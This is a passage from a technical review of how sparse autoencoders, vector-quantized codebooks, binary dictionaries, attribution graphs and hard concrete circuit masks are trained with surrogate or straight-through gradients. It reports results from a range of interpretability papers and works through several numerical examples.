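McDougall and colleagues kept the bandwidth of 0.001 and the batch size of 4,096, and used a squared penalty around a target L0. They also added a penalty on latents that fire too often. A latent's firing rate is its average contribution to L0, so the same window can be used to estimate this penalty's gradient. In effect, $\lambda$ is higher for frequent latents. An aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

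*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) used JumpReLU for SAEs on three Qwen3 chat models. Its survey of public suites lists two large ones that use TopK instead, LlamaScope and Qwen-Scope. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical text only. The table applies the earlier calculation to each project's settings. It assumes activations of about unit length, the same common and rare latents, and 4,096 entries per activation vector for Anthropic's recipe.

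| Project | Bandwidth | Batch size | Examples per batch, common latent | Examples per batch, rare latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 0.001 | 4,096 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| McDougall and colleagues | 0.001 | 4,096 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| He and colleagues | 0.001 | 20,480 | 10 | 0.002 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 0.001 | 2,048 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Conerly and colleagues | 0.031 (rescaled) | 32,768 | 512 | 0.1 |

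The length of the run matters as much as the batch size. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 49 million tokens, with dictionaries of up to about a million latents. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about 490 times, and only about five of those activations would fall in the window around its threshold. Training on a single subject helps, because medical concepts come up far more often in medical text than in general text, but training would still barely adjust the thresholds for the rarest concepts in the dictionary.

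## Dictionaries with codebook or on-off codes

When a JumpReLU latent fires, its activation value varies smoothly, so ordinary backpropagation trains the encoder through that value. Some dictionaries discard the value and record only which entries are on. Their encoders get no ordinary gradient from the reconstruction error, so they learn from that error only through a surrogate gradient.

### Nearest codes and copied gradients

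The best-known method of this kind is vector quantization, first used for data compression. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) applied its standard neural version, an autoencoder called the VQ-VAE, to images, video and speech. The encoder turns an input into a vector $\mathbf{e}$. The network then replaces $\mathbf{e}$ with the nearest vector $\mathbf{q}$ in a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes, and the decoder reconstructs the input from $\mathbf{q}$ alone. In the backward pass, the STE copies the gradient at $\mathbf{q}$ to $\mathbf{e}$ unchanged, as if the lookup had not happened.

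The copied gradient bypasses the codebook, so the codes need a loss of their own. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\mathbf{q}) + \|\text{sg}[\mathbf{e}] - \mathbf{q}\|^2 + \beta\, \|\mathbf{e} - \text{sg}[\mathbf{q}]\|^2,$$

where sg means that training treats the bracketed vector as a constant. The middle term pulls the chosen code towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the output towards the code. Without it, the outputs could keep growing while the codes lagged behind. The experiments used $\beta = 0.25$, and results barely changed for values between 0.1 and 2. Many implementations replace the middle term with a moving average, which sets each code to the recent mean of the outputs nearest to it.

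A two-dimensional example shows what the copying leaves out. Let the codebook contain $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (1, 1.4)$. Outputs whose second coordinate is below 0.7 are nearer to $\mathbf{a}$ and make up its cell. Two such outputs are $(1, 0.1)$, which is close to $\mathbf{a}$, and $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is close to the boundary. For both, let the reconstruction loss be the squared distance from the chosen code to $(1, 0.6)$. The loss is 0.36 at $\mathbf{a}$ and 0.64 at $\mathbf{b}$, so $\mathbf{a}$ is the better code for both outputs.

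The gradient at $\mathbf{a}$ is $(0, -1.2)$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it moves both outputs up by 0.12. The first goes to $(1, 0.22)$, and its loss stays at 0.36. The second goes to $(0.8, 0.72)$, which is in $\mathbf{b}$'s cell, and its loss rises to 0.64. The gradient at $\mathbf{b}$ then pushes the second output back down. If the codes stay fixed, both outputs eventually hover around the boundary, and a commitment loss with $\beta = 0.25$ is too weak to prevent this.

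The decoder receives the same vector for every encoder output in a cell, so moving an output within its cell does not change the reconstruction loss. The true gradient of the expected reconstruction loss with respect to the encoder therefore comes entirely from outputs crossing cell boundaries, and the copied gradient does not estimate this boundary term.

The method still works well in many cases. On CIFAR-10, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per colour value (lower is better), compared with 4.51 for a VAE with continuous codes and 5.14 for VIMCO, a score-function method that used 50 samples per input. Van den Oord and colleagues also tried training with a relaxation from scratch, but the decoder learned to undo the relaxation, so no quantization took place.

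### Codebook collapse

Large codebooks tend to collapse, meaning most of their codes go unused. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) attribute this to changes in the encoder during training. If the encoder is frozen, codebook training is a form of k-means clustering, and a codebook that starts at a k-means solution stays there. In a VQ-VAE, the encoder keeps changing, but each training step updates only the codes that some input selected. As the encoder's outputs shift, an unselected code can stop being the nearest code to any of them, and it then gets no more updates.

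Collapse may also reinforce itself. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *NSVQ* that when fewer codes are in use, the encoder's outputs lie farther from their codes, which makes the copied gradient less accurate and can further misdirect the encoder's training. In their comparison on ImageNet, a standard VQGAN (a VQ-VAE with an extra network that judges how realistic its images look) used only about 900 of its 65,536 codes (1.4 per cent).

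In *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023) measure the accuracy of the copied gradient by comparing it with the gradient of the same network without quantization. For a smooth enough decoder, the gap between the two gradients is at most proportional to the distance between $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{q}$. They warn, however, that a collapsed network can easily reach a gap of zero, because its encoder learns to output the few remaining codes exactly. The gap also doesn't measure the bias of the estimate, because a network without quantization has no hard choice and its gradient contains no boundary term.

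They tested several fixes on image classifiers with 1,024 codes. One gives all codes a shared, trainable shift and scale, so that unselected codes move with selected ones. Another updates the codebook before the rest of the network, which keeps outputs close to their codes. They measured code use by perplexity, the number of equally common codes that would give the same entropy. For AlexNet, a small classifier, the shared shift and scale raised accuracy from 47.2 to 55.7 per cent and perplexity from 11 to 648. Alternating updates raised accuracy to 52.8 per cent with a perplexity of only 66, so much of the improvement is possible without using most of the codebook.

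Newer methods have largely solved the problem of unused codes on standard image benchmarks. In the *NSVQ* comparison, seven methods used every code in codebooks of about 65,000 codes. A code counted as used if it was selected at least once in the whole validation set, and *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out that such a count does not show how evenly a network uses its codes. The seven methods also differed in quality. Their reconstruction FID, which measures how far the statistics of reconstructed images are from those of the originals, ranged from 2.10 to 2.88 (lower is better).

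### The rotation trick

*Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (Fifty, Junkins et al., 2024) proposes a surrogate gradient that depends on where an encoder output lies in its cell. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats the codebook vector $\mathbf{q}$ as a rotated and rescaled copy of the encoder output $\mathbf{e}$, with the rotation and scale held constant. Backpropagation therefore rotates the gradient by the angle between the two vectors before it reaches the encoder.

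In the earlier example, the output $(0.8, 0.6)$ has length 1 and lies about 37 degrees from $\mathbf{a}$. Suppose training would move an output at $\mathbf{a}$ outwards by $(0.5, 0)$. The STE applies the same step to $(0.8, 0.6)$, moving it to $(1.3, 0.6)$, which is still in its cell. The rotation trick rotates the step to $(0.4, 0.3)$, so the output moves to $(1.2, 0.9)$ and selects $\mathbf{b}$. Outward steps can therefore lead outputs to select unused codes. Inward steps draw the outputs in a cell together, which reduces their distance to the code.

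Fifty and colleagues changed the backward pass and kept all other settings the same. Code use in the table is the share of codes selected in each batch.

| Model | Codes | Code use, STE | Code use, rotation | FID, STE | FID, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE | 1,024 | 100% | 97% | 106.1 | 85.7 |
| VQ-VAE | 8,192 | 100% | 99% | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| VQGAN for latent diffusion | 8,192 | 15% | 86% | 0.53 | 0.27 |
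| VQGAN for latent diffusion | 16,384 | 2% | 27% | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| ViT-VQGAN | 8,192 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 29.2 | 11.2 |

The surrogate alone can therefore greatly change which codes a network uses. A codebook with 27 per cent of its codes in use is a different dictionary from one with 2 per cent, even though both networks had the same training loss.

Fifty and colleagues also gave the encoder the exact gradient of the network without quantization, which reduces Huh and colleagues' gap to zero. For the VQ-VAE with 8,192 codes, this made FID worse, from 19.0 to 25.4. They suggest that the encoder then trained as an ordinary autoencoder while the decoder trained on discrete codes. Reducing the distance between encoder outputs and codes seems to help, but correcting the gradient for that distance does not.

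Fifty and colleagues designed the rotation trick geometrically and do not derive it as an estimate of the true gradient. The trick depends on where the origin is, and they expect it to do worse than the STE when outputs or codes are close to zero, because the angle between them can then be very large.

### Codebook Features

To make language models easier to interpret, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) places a codebook, typically of 10,000 codes, at the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between words), each feedforward block, or both. The network finds the $k$ codes most similar in direction to the activation vector and passes on their unweighted sum, so a code is either present or absent. Choosing 8 of 10,000 codes conveys at most 91 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision can hold 16,384 bits.

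Tamkin and colleagues fine-tune all of a trained model to predict the next token, using the STE to pass gradients through the codebooks. An extra loss keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. With 8 codes per attention head, a model with 410 million parameters predicted 46.7 per cent of tokens in Wikipedia text correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored about the same as the codebook model, so adding codebooks reduced accuracy roughly as much as shrinking the model by more than half. Using 64 codes per head recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Codebooks on the feedforward blocks did worse, at 42.5 per cent with 100 codes, but splitting each vector into 16 pieces with separate codebooks raised accuracy to 48.5 per cent.

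To test whether codes affect the model's behaviour, the team looked for codes that were active on most of a text about one topic, picked suitable ones by hand, and switched them on while the model generated text. The table shows the percentage of generated texts that mentioned the topic. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition.

| Topic | No steering | One code per codebook | All codes in the codebook |
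|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Movie | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Song | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

As with finished masks, these interventions are valid whichever gradient trained the codes, but they cover only a few hand-picked topics. Many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance, according to *codebook features*, Stanford AI Lab's summary of the project.

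Tamkin and colleagues got cleaner results on a synthetic task, in which they trained small models on number sequences from a machine with 100 hidden states, each with ten possible successors. Codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, against 70.5 per cent for the best matching neurons, and swapping the codes for one state with those for another changed the model's predictions accordingly. But the model they analyzed, which had one active code per codebook, made valid transitions only 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.8 per cent for the model without codebooks. A model with 128 active codes per codebook reached 95.8 per cent.

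Most codes in the analyzed model were dead. Each codebook had 10,000 codes, of which between 11 and 3,071 were in use. A low count isn't always a fault. The codebook with 11 active codes was in the first feedforward block, where codes responded to individual digits, and there are only ten digits. Starting with fewer codes gave worse accuracy, so the spare codes seem to help during training even if the finished model never uses them.

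The codes explain the fine-tuned model, not the original one. They are part of the fine-tuned model's computation, so there is no separate reconstruction that could be unfaithful to it. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the Wikipedia model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31.2 per cent. Anyone checking an existing model for dangerous behaviour would therefore need evidence that fine-tuning had preserved that behaviour, and next-token accuracy is a weak test of this.

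### On-off latents

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, changed the dictionary, not the language model. They started from TopK SAEs and transcoders and set each selected latent to 1 if its value was positive. Many ordinary latents have a clear meaning only when strongly active, and researchers worry that the exact strength of an activation can carry information they cannot interpret. An on-off latent has the same strength whenever it is active, so its strength cannot carry such information.

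In the backward pass, Quirke and colleagues replaced the step's derivative with that of a sigmoid. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar on-off dictionary that uses the same replacement. Quirke and colleagues found that a temperature of 2 made training more stable. If the temperature divides the input, as it usually does, a latent with an input of 10 gets a slope of 0.0033 instead of 0.00005, so strongly active latents keep learning for longer. Latents outside the top $k$ get no gradient from the reconstruction error. Binary SAEs collapsed almost completely under Adam, and the team trained them with Signum, an optimizer that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. They trained most of their other dictionaries for the same model with Adam, so comparisons between binary and continuous SAEs may partly reflect the difference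 in optimizer.

The main experiments used transcoders for the language model SmolLM2-135M. Inserting a binary transcoder harmed the model's predictions more than inserting a continuous one. The team scored interpretability with automated tests much like Rajamanoharan and colleagues', except that the judge, a language model, decided only whether a latent was active. Binary latents matched or beat continuous ones when all latents counted equally, but often scored worse when latents were weighted by how often they fire.

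The difference came from latents that fire very often, which tended to be hard to interpret. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on over half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10 per cent. Quirke and colleagues think that the information once held in weak activations moved into the very frequent latents, and they do not recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes. But in their one run on a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary transcoder scored higher even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests.

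The scores can also be too high. One binary latent for the word "search" had perfect scores but did not activate on several uses of the word. The tests used randomly chosen text as negative examples, and such text rarely contains these cases.

The same paper compares the sigmoid surrogate with Gumbel-Softmax on similar tools. Gumbel-Softmax improved reconstruction but could make training unstable when combined with TopK, possibly because it relaxes a single choice among several options, whereas TopK picks $k$ latents jointly. Training became stable when the team replaced TopK with GroupMax, a new function that divides the latents into $k$ groups and keeps the largest in each.

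The table shows how well a few latents from each kind of transcoder predicted labelled concepts. The scores are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary, sigmoid | Binary, sigmoid, fine-tuned | Binary, Gumbel-Softmax with GroupMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 64.0 | 69.5 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |

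The Gumbel-Softmax version beat the plain sigmoid version in every layer, but outside layer 0 the differences were under one point and within the margin of error. The comparison may also be unfair, because the methods description lists the Gumbel-Softmax version among the models the team fine-tuned for this test, but the label on its results doesn't mark it as fine-tuned. If it was fine-tuned, it should be compared with the fine-tuned sigmoid version, which it beat only in layer 0.

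Even a clear win would not show that Gumbel-Softmax gives the better gradient, because the activation function changed as well. TopK lets any $k$ latents be active together, while GroupMax allows only one latent per group, so with $k = 32$ each latent competes with only a thirty-second of the dictionary. This difference could affect reconstruction and the number of dead latents regardless of the gradient. Grouping also does not guarantee that latents are used evenly. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, trained a grouped Gumbel-Softmax autoencoder on images and added a penalty to stop a few units in each group from being selected nearly every time. Training GroupMax with the sigmoid surrogate would separate the effect of the estimator from that of the grouping, but the probing results include no such run.

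## TopK and gated dictionaries, which avoid the straight-through estimator

Unlike on-off dictionaries, TopK and Gated SAEs keep continuous activation values. They also use no surrogate gradient for the on-off choice. In a TopK SAE, the gradient omits the effect of this choice, while a Gated SAE trains the choice on a second, smoother loss.

### The swaps that TopK training ignores

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) scaled a 2013 method to a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. The encoder gives each latent a score (its pre-activation), keeps the $k$ largest scores as activation values and sets the rest to zero. L0 therefore never exceeds $k$, so the main loss is just the squared reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. There are also no thresholds to train. Gao and colleagues note that if the encoder has no offsets, this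 is a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by example so that exactly $k$ latents fire.

Backpropagation treats the selection as fixed. Selected latents get their ordinary derivative and all others get zero. But a small change to the encoder can also make one latent overtake another. Suppose latents $A$ and $B$ tie for last place with a score of $\theta$, and let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of the input that the other selected latents and the decoder's offset leave unexplained. Replacing $A$ with $B$ changes the squared error by

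$$2\theta\,(\mathbf{d}_A - \mathbf{d}_B)\cdot\mathbf{r}.$$

The boundary term averages such changes over examples with a tie at the cutoff, weighted by how common those ties are. JumpReLU training estimates the equivalent term for its thresholds, but TopK training omits it.

Let $\theta = 0.3$, $\mathbf{d}_A\cdot\mathbf{r} = 0.35$ and $\mathbf{d}_B\cdot\mathbf{r} = 0.6$. Firing $A$ lowers the squared error by 0.12 and firing $B$ by 0.27, so $B$ is the better choice. If $A$'s score is very slightly higher, $B$ does not fire and gets no gradient. The gradient for $A$ raises its score, because the best value for $A$ is 0.35, so backpropagation widens the lead of the worse latent in this example.

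The dropped term can be small. If each latent's encoder direction equals its dictionary direction, and neither $A$ nor $B$ overlaps with the other active latents, then $\mathbf{d}_A\cdot\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{d}_B\cdot\mathbf{r}$ both equal $\theta$ and a swap does not change the loss. Gao and colleagues start training with parallel encoder and dictionary directions, but allow them to diverge afterwards. Some overlap is also unavoidable in a dictionary with more latents than the activation vector has entries.

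At the same L0, Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU and ProLU SAEs and about as well as Gated SAEs. They also held each example's selected latents fixed and searched for activation values that reconstructed better. This tended to raise the values in ReLU SAEs, where the L1 penalty had shrunk them, but not in TopK SAEs. Because the set of latents never changes, this test gives little evidence about the effect of the dropped term.

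### Repairs for latents that stop winning

A latent that never makes the top $k$ gets no gradient, so training cannot improve it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 audit of SAE latents, identifies this as TopK's own failure mode. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures.

Their main repair is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Training flags a latent as dead if it has not fired for, typically, 10 million tokens. On each example, the 512 dead latents with the highest scores try to reconstruct the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that the live latents left behind. If $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is their attempt, the full loss is

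$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2.$$

This adds about 10 per cent to the compute required. Together with the parallel starting directions, it cut the share of dead latents to 7 per cent in the 16-million-latent SAE, which still leaves more than a million dead.

AuxK gives dead latents a gradient, but that gradient doesn't estimate the boundary term. The boundary term depends on whether a latent would do better than the one it would displace, while AuxK trains dead latents to jointly reconstruct the remaining error. AuxK also does nothing for live latents. A latent that fires once in 5 million tokens never counts as dead, and it gets no gradient from the many examples on which it narrowly misses the top k.

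Some latents are dead before training begins, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) show in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. If the activations have a large mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, a latent's score is mostly the constant $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}$. When this constant is very negative, no input can lift the score above zero. When it is only modestly positive, the latent always loses to others with larger constants. Simon and colleagues predict the share of latents that never win from the ratio $\gamma$ of the mean's length to that of the vector of standard deviations:

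$$\Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t_k$ depends on the fraction of latents that TopK selects, and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 test examples. The protein-structure model AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of roughly 15. With that value and 64 of 8,192 latents selected, the formula gives 98 per cent, which matches what Simon and colleagues observed on AlphaFold3 at the start of training.

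AuxK helped latents whose scores were too low to make the top K, but not those whose scores were permanently negative, and in the worst models more than 75 per cent of latents stayed dead. Subtracting the mean from the activations beforehand brought the initial share of dead latents for AlphaFold3 below 5 per cent. Language models were easier, and the team could train an SAE with no dead latents for every one in the study.

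Other researchers have put a surrogate back into TopK. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) trains adapters (small additions to a language model's weights) that contain a TopK step. The forward pass uses the hard selection, and the backward pass uses $k$ times a softmax of the scores, so every latent gets some gradient. The softmax usually responds most to the highest scores, whereas the boundary term that TopK omits depends only on scores at the cutoff, so this surrogate can keep latents alive without approximating that term. *SoftSAE* (2026) instead relaxes the selection by giving each latent a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to a budget that a small network predicts for each input, and a later phase of training returns to hard selection.

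### One cutoff for a whole batch

With a fixed $k$, the SAE uses as many latents on a simple token as on a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the $n \times k$ largest activations across $n$ examples. Some tokens then used a single latent and others used more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK and has fidelity comparable to JumpReLU's.

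The gradient in BatchTopK follows the same rule as in TopK, but a latent selected on one text can now displace a different latent on another text. With batches of 4,096 and $k = 32$, about 131,000 activations survive, so no single example has much effect on the cutoff, which works almost like one threshold shared by the whole dictionary. JumpReLU sets each latent's threshold by balancing benefit against penalty, whereas BatchTopK applies the same cutoff to a latent whose borderline firings help a lot and one whose borderline firings barely help. The encoder can't easily compensate by raising the first latent's scores, because the scores are also the activation values and the reconstruction would suffer.

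After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, so that the latents active on one text don't depend on which other texts are in the batch. They calculate this threshold by averaging the smallest surviving activation from each of many batches. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold, which they set without using gradients.

### How Gated SAEs train the gate

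Shortly before the JumpReLU paper, much the same team proposed the Gated SAE in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). Each latent has two scores. It fires if its gate score $\pi_i$ is positive, and its magnitude score sets its activation value. Both scores use the same encoder direction, with different scales and offsets, which makes the unit mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU.

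The obvious loss, reconstruction error plus a count of open gates, would give the gate no gradient because of the step function. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use three terms instead:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) \;+\; \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}))\|^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on positive gate scores. The third is the error when the input is reconstructed from the gate scores through a frozen copy of the decoder, so this term does not update the decoder. Without the freeze, the decoder would adapt to gate scores that the L1 penalty has shrunk. The extra reconstruction increases the compute for each training update by about 50 per cent.

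The last two terms have kinks but no jumps, so backpropagation can compute their gradient for the gate without a boundary term. But SAE users care about a different objective. In the earlier example of a single latent with inputs $z$ spread evenly between 0 and 2, if the gate score is $z - \theta$, the last two terms are smallest at $\theta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ the gate therefore opens at 0.5, although the best threshold for an L0 penalty of 1 is 1. Once the gate is open, the magnitude score can supply the full value $z$, so the shrinkage affects only the gate. Setting $\lambda = 2$ would correct the threshold in this example, but when many latents overlap, there may be no single $\lambda$ that gives all of them the thresholds an L0 penalty would.

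As in TopK, backpropagation in gated training ignores how the first loss term depends on which gates are open. The frozen decoder also means that the combined update is not the gradient of the three-term loss, so standard convergence theory does not apply directly.

The gate depends heavily on its auxiliary loss. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant whose latents can take negative values. Without the auxiliary reconstruction, 98 per cent of its latents died, and inserting the SAE's output into the language model recovered only 27 per cent of the performance lost by replacing the activations with zeros. The paper's standard Gated SAEs used both the auxiliary loss and periodic resets, but in one setting about 84 per cent of their latents were still dead. Gao and colleagues found few dead latents in their Gated SAEs, so the problem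 varies with the setup.

### Attribution graphs hold the selection fixed too

Researchers also take derivatives through trained SAEs. An attribution graph maps how latents at one layer influence latents at a later one. Each entry is the derivative of a later latent's score with respect to an earlier latent's activation. Multiplying an earlier latent's entries by a proposed change in its activation, such as switching it off, predicts how every later score will change. The standard graph includes these predictions only for later latents that were already active.

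In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often that goes wrong. A latent's margin is the distance its score must move before it enters or leaves the selection. Suppose $k = 2$ and the top three scores are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30. Switching off an earlier latent lowers the second score by 0.02, which is more than its margin of 0.01. The second latent drops out, so its activation falls from 0.31 to 0, and the third latent's activation rises from 0 to 0.30. The standard graph instead predicts a change of only $-0.02$ for the second latent and none for the third.

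Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to each score and then applies the TopK rule again. It is exact in the example, and Li proves that it is exact whenever the part of the model between the two layers responds linearly to the intervention.

The tests used public SAEs for Pythia, a family of small open language models. At each of 512 positions in held-out text, Li switched off each active latent in turn. The errors below are medians, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For cases where the selection changed, the third column gives the average share of the squared change in activation values that came from latents entering or leaving the selection.

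| SAE pair | Selection changed | Share from entering or leaving latents | Error, standard graph | Error, margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 84% | 77% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 74% | 84% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 89% | 75% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 89% | 73% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 88% | 80% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
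| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last row shows that the jump makes the standard graph inaccurate. Latents in the ReLU SAEs switched on or off in 69 per cent of cases, but the standard graph was already accurate because their values pass through zero without a jump. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two kinds of SAE were also trained with different libraries and data budgets.

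The ranking has to be redone because the cutoff changes when the scores of competing latents change. Tracking all the scores but comparing them with the old cutoff gave an error of 0.516 on the first pair, with three intervention strengths pooled, against 0.033 for the margin graph.

When Li switched off all 16 active latents at once on the first pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631, because the model's response to such a large change is far from linear. Running the model again gives the exact answer and was faster, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a GPU, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph. Li advises anyone who needs only the new activation values to recompute them.

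### Better activation values, worse predictions of the output

Li then tested whether the more accurate activation values also predict the model's behaviour better. The test used the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4 on subject-verb agreement, where the model should score "are" above "is" after a plural subject. For each intervention, Li wrote the predicted activation values into the model at layer 4, ran the rest of the model, and compared the shift in the verbs' relative scores with the shift the real intervention caused. The table gives mean errors over 4,893 interventions, in logits (the model's raw scores for each word).

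| Values written into the model | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus randomly chosen new latents | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new values | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no change. Even the exact values did badly, so errors in predicting them can't be the main cause.

Li's explanation concerns the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the earlier example, one latent leaves at 0.31 and another enters at 0.30. If their dictionary directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction moves by 0.43, even though the only score that changed moved by 0.02. If the model's own activation barely moved, the reconstruction error must change by almost the opposite amount to cancel the swap. Li's procedure keeps the error from before the intervention, so nothing cancels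 the swap's effect on the model. The standard graph does better because it omits the swap, and the model's own activation never makes the corresponding change.

Measurements on the five TopK pairs support this. The entering and leaving latents typically changed the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the whole activation changed. On the ReLU pair, the ratio was 0.045. The output test covered one pair of SAEs and one task. Li planned a second task, but the model performed too poorly on it to meet a preset standard.

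The same cancellation matters in graphs that span several layers. Li predicted latents two layers ahead by passing decoded activation values through the middle SAE. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.996 even with exact middle values. Taking the derivative through the model's own activations, and using an SAE only at the end, gave an error of 0.053.

Cutoffs also make graphs from different training runs look less alike. Li trained SAEs from six random starting points and rewrote each run's latents as combinations of another run's. This reproduced 85 per cent of a graph, measured by squared size, but only 47 per cent when the other run's graph included only its active latents. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the difference.

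### From reading a dictionary back to training one

TopK avoids the straight-through estimator but keeps the discontinuity, and a derivative that holds the selection fixed can mislead during training as well as afterwards. Training changes the encoder in tiny steps, and smaller changes cause fewer swaps in the selection. In Li's tests, reducing a latent by 10 per cent changed the next layer's selection in only 19 to 25 per cent of cases. But each swap is still a full jump, however small the change that causes it. If halving the step halves the number of swaps, their average effect per unit of change stays the same, which is why the boundary term doesn't vanish for small steps.

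For training, however, the jump in the loss matters, not the jump in the activation values. If two tied latents would explain the remaining error equally well, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, even though one value drops to zero and the other rises from zero. TopK's gradient could therefore be nearly correct despite frequent swaps, which would fit its good reconstruction results. One could check this on a trained SAE by averaging $2\theta\,(\mathbf{d}_A - \mathbf{d}_B)\cdot\mathbf{r}$ over near-ties, separately for each latent, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Li reports such a measurement.

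## Learned masks that isolate a circuit

A circuit mask is fixed for a whole task, whereas a sparse autoencoder's active latents are selected separately for each input. As with rounded weights, averaging over data therefore does not smooth the loss, so the true gradient for a hard gate is zero almost everywhere. Researchers either relax the gates during training or keep them hard and use a straight-through estimator.

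### Hard concrete gates

The standard random gate comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, who wanted to make networks smaller by removing weights. They rejected the straight-through estimator because its gradients are biased. They also rejected the ordinary Gumbel-Softmax gate, because it never reaches exactly 0 and so never removes anything during training. Their hard concrete gate stretches that soft gate slightly and then clips it:

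$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + a}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)).$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $a$ is the parameter to train and $\beta$ is the temperature. Stretching spreads $s$ over the range from $-0.1$ to 1.1, and clipping then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $a = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gate is fully shut on 23 per cent of draws, fully open on another 23 per cent and partly open on the rest.

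The probability that a gate is not fully shut has a simple formula:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(a - \beta \log \tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right) \approx \sigma(a + 2.4\,\beta).$$

Summing this over all gates gives the expected L0, so the gradient of the sparsity penalty can be computed exactly, without sampling. The gradient of the task loss with respect to $a$ comes from ordinary backpropagation through $z$. Clipping leaves $z$ continuous, though not differentiable everywhere, so this gradient is unbiased for the loss with soft gates. Samples clipped to exactly 0 or 1 contribute nothing to it.

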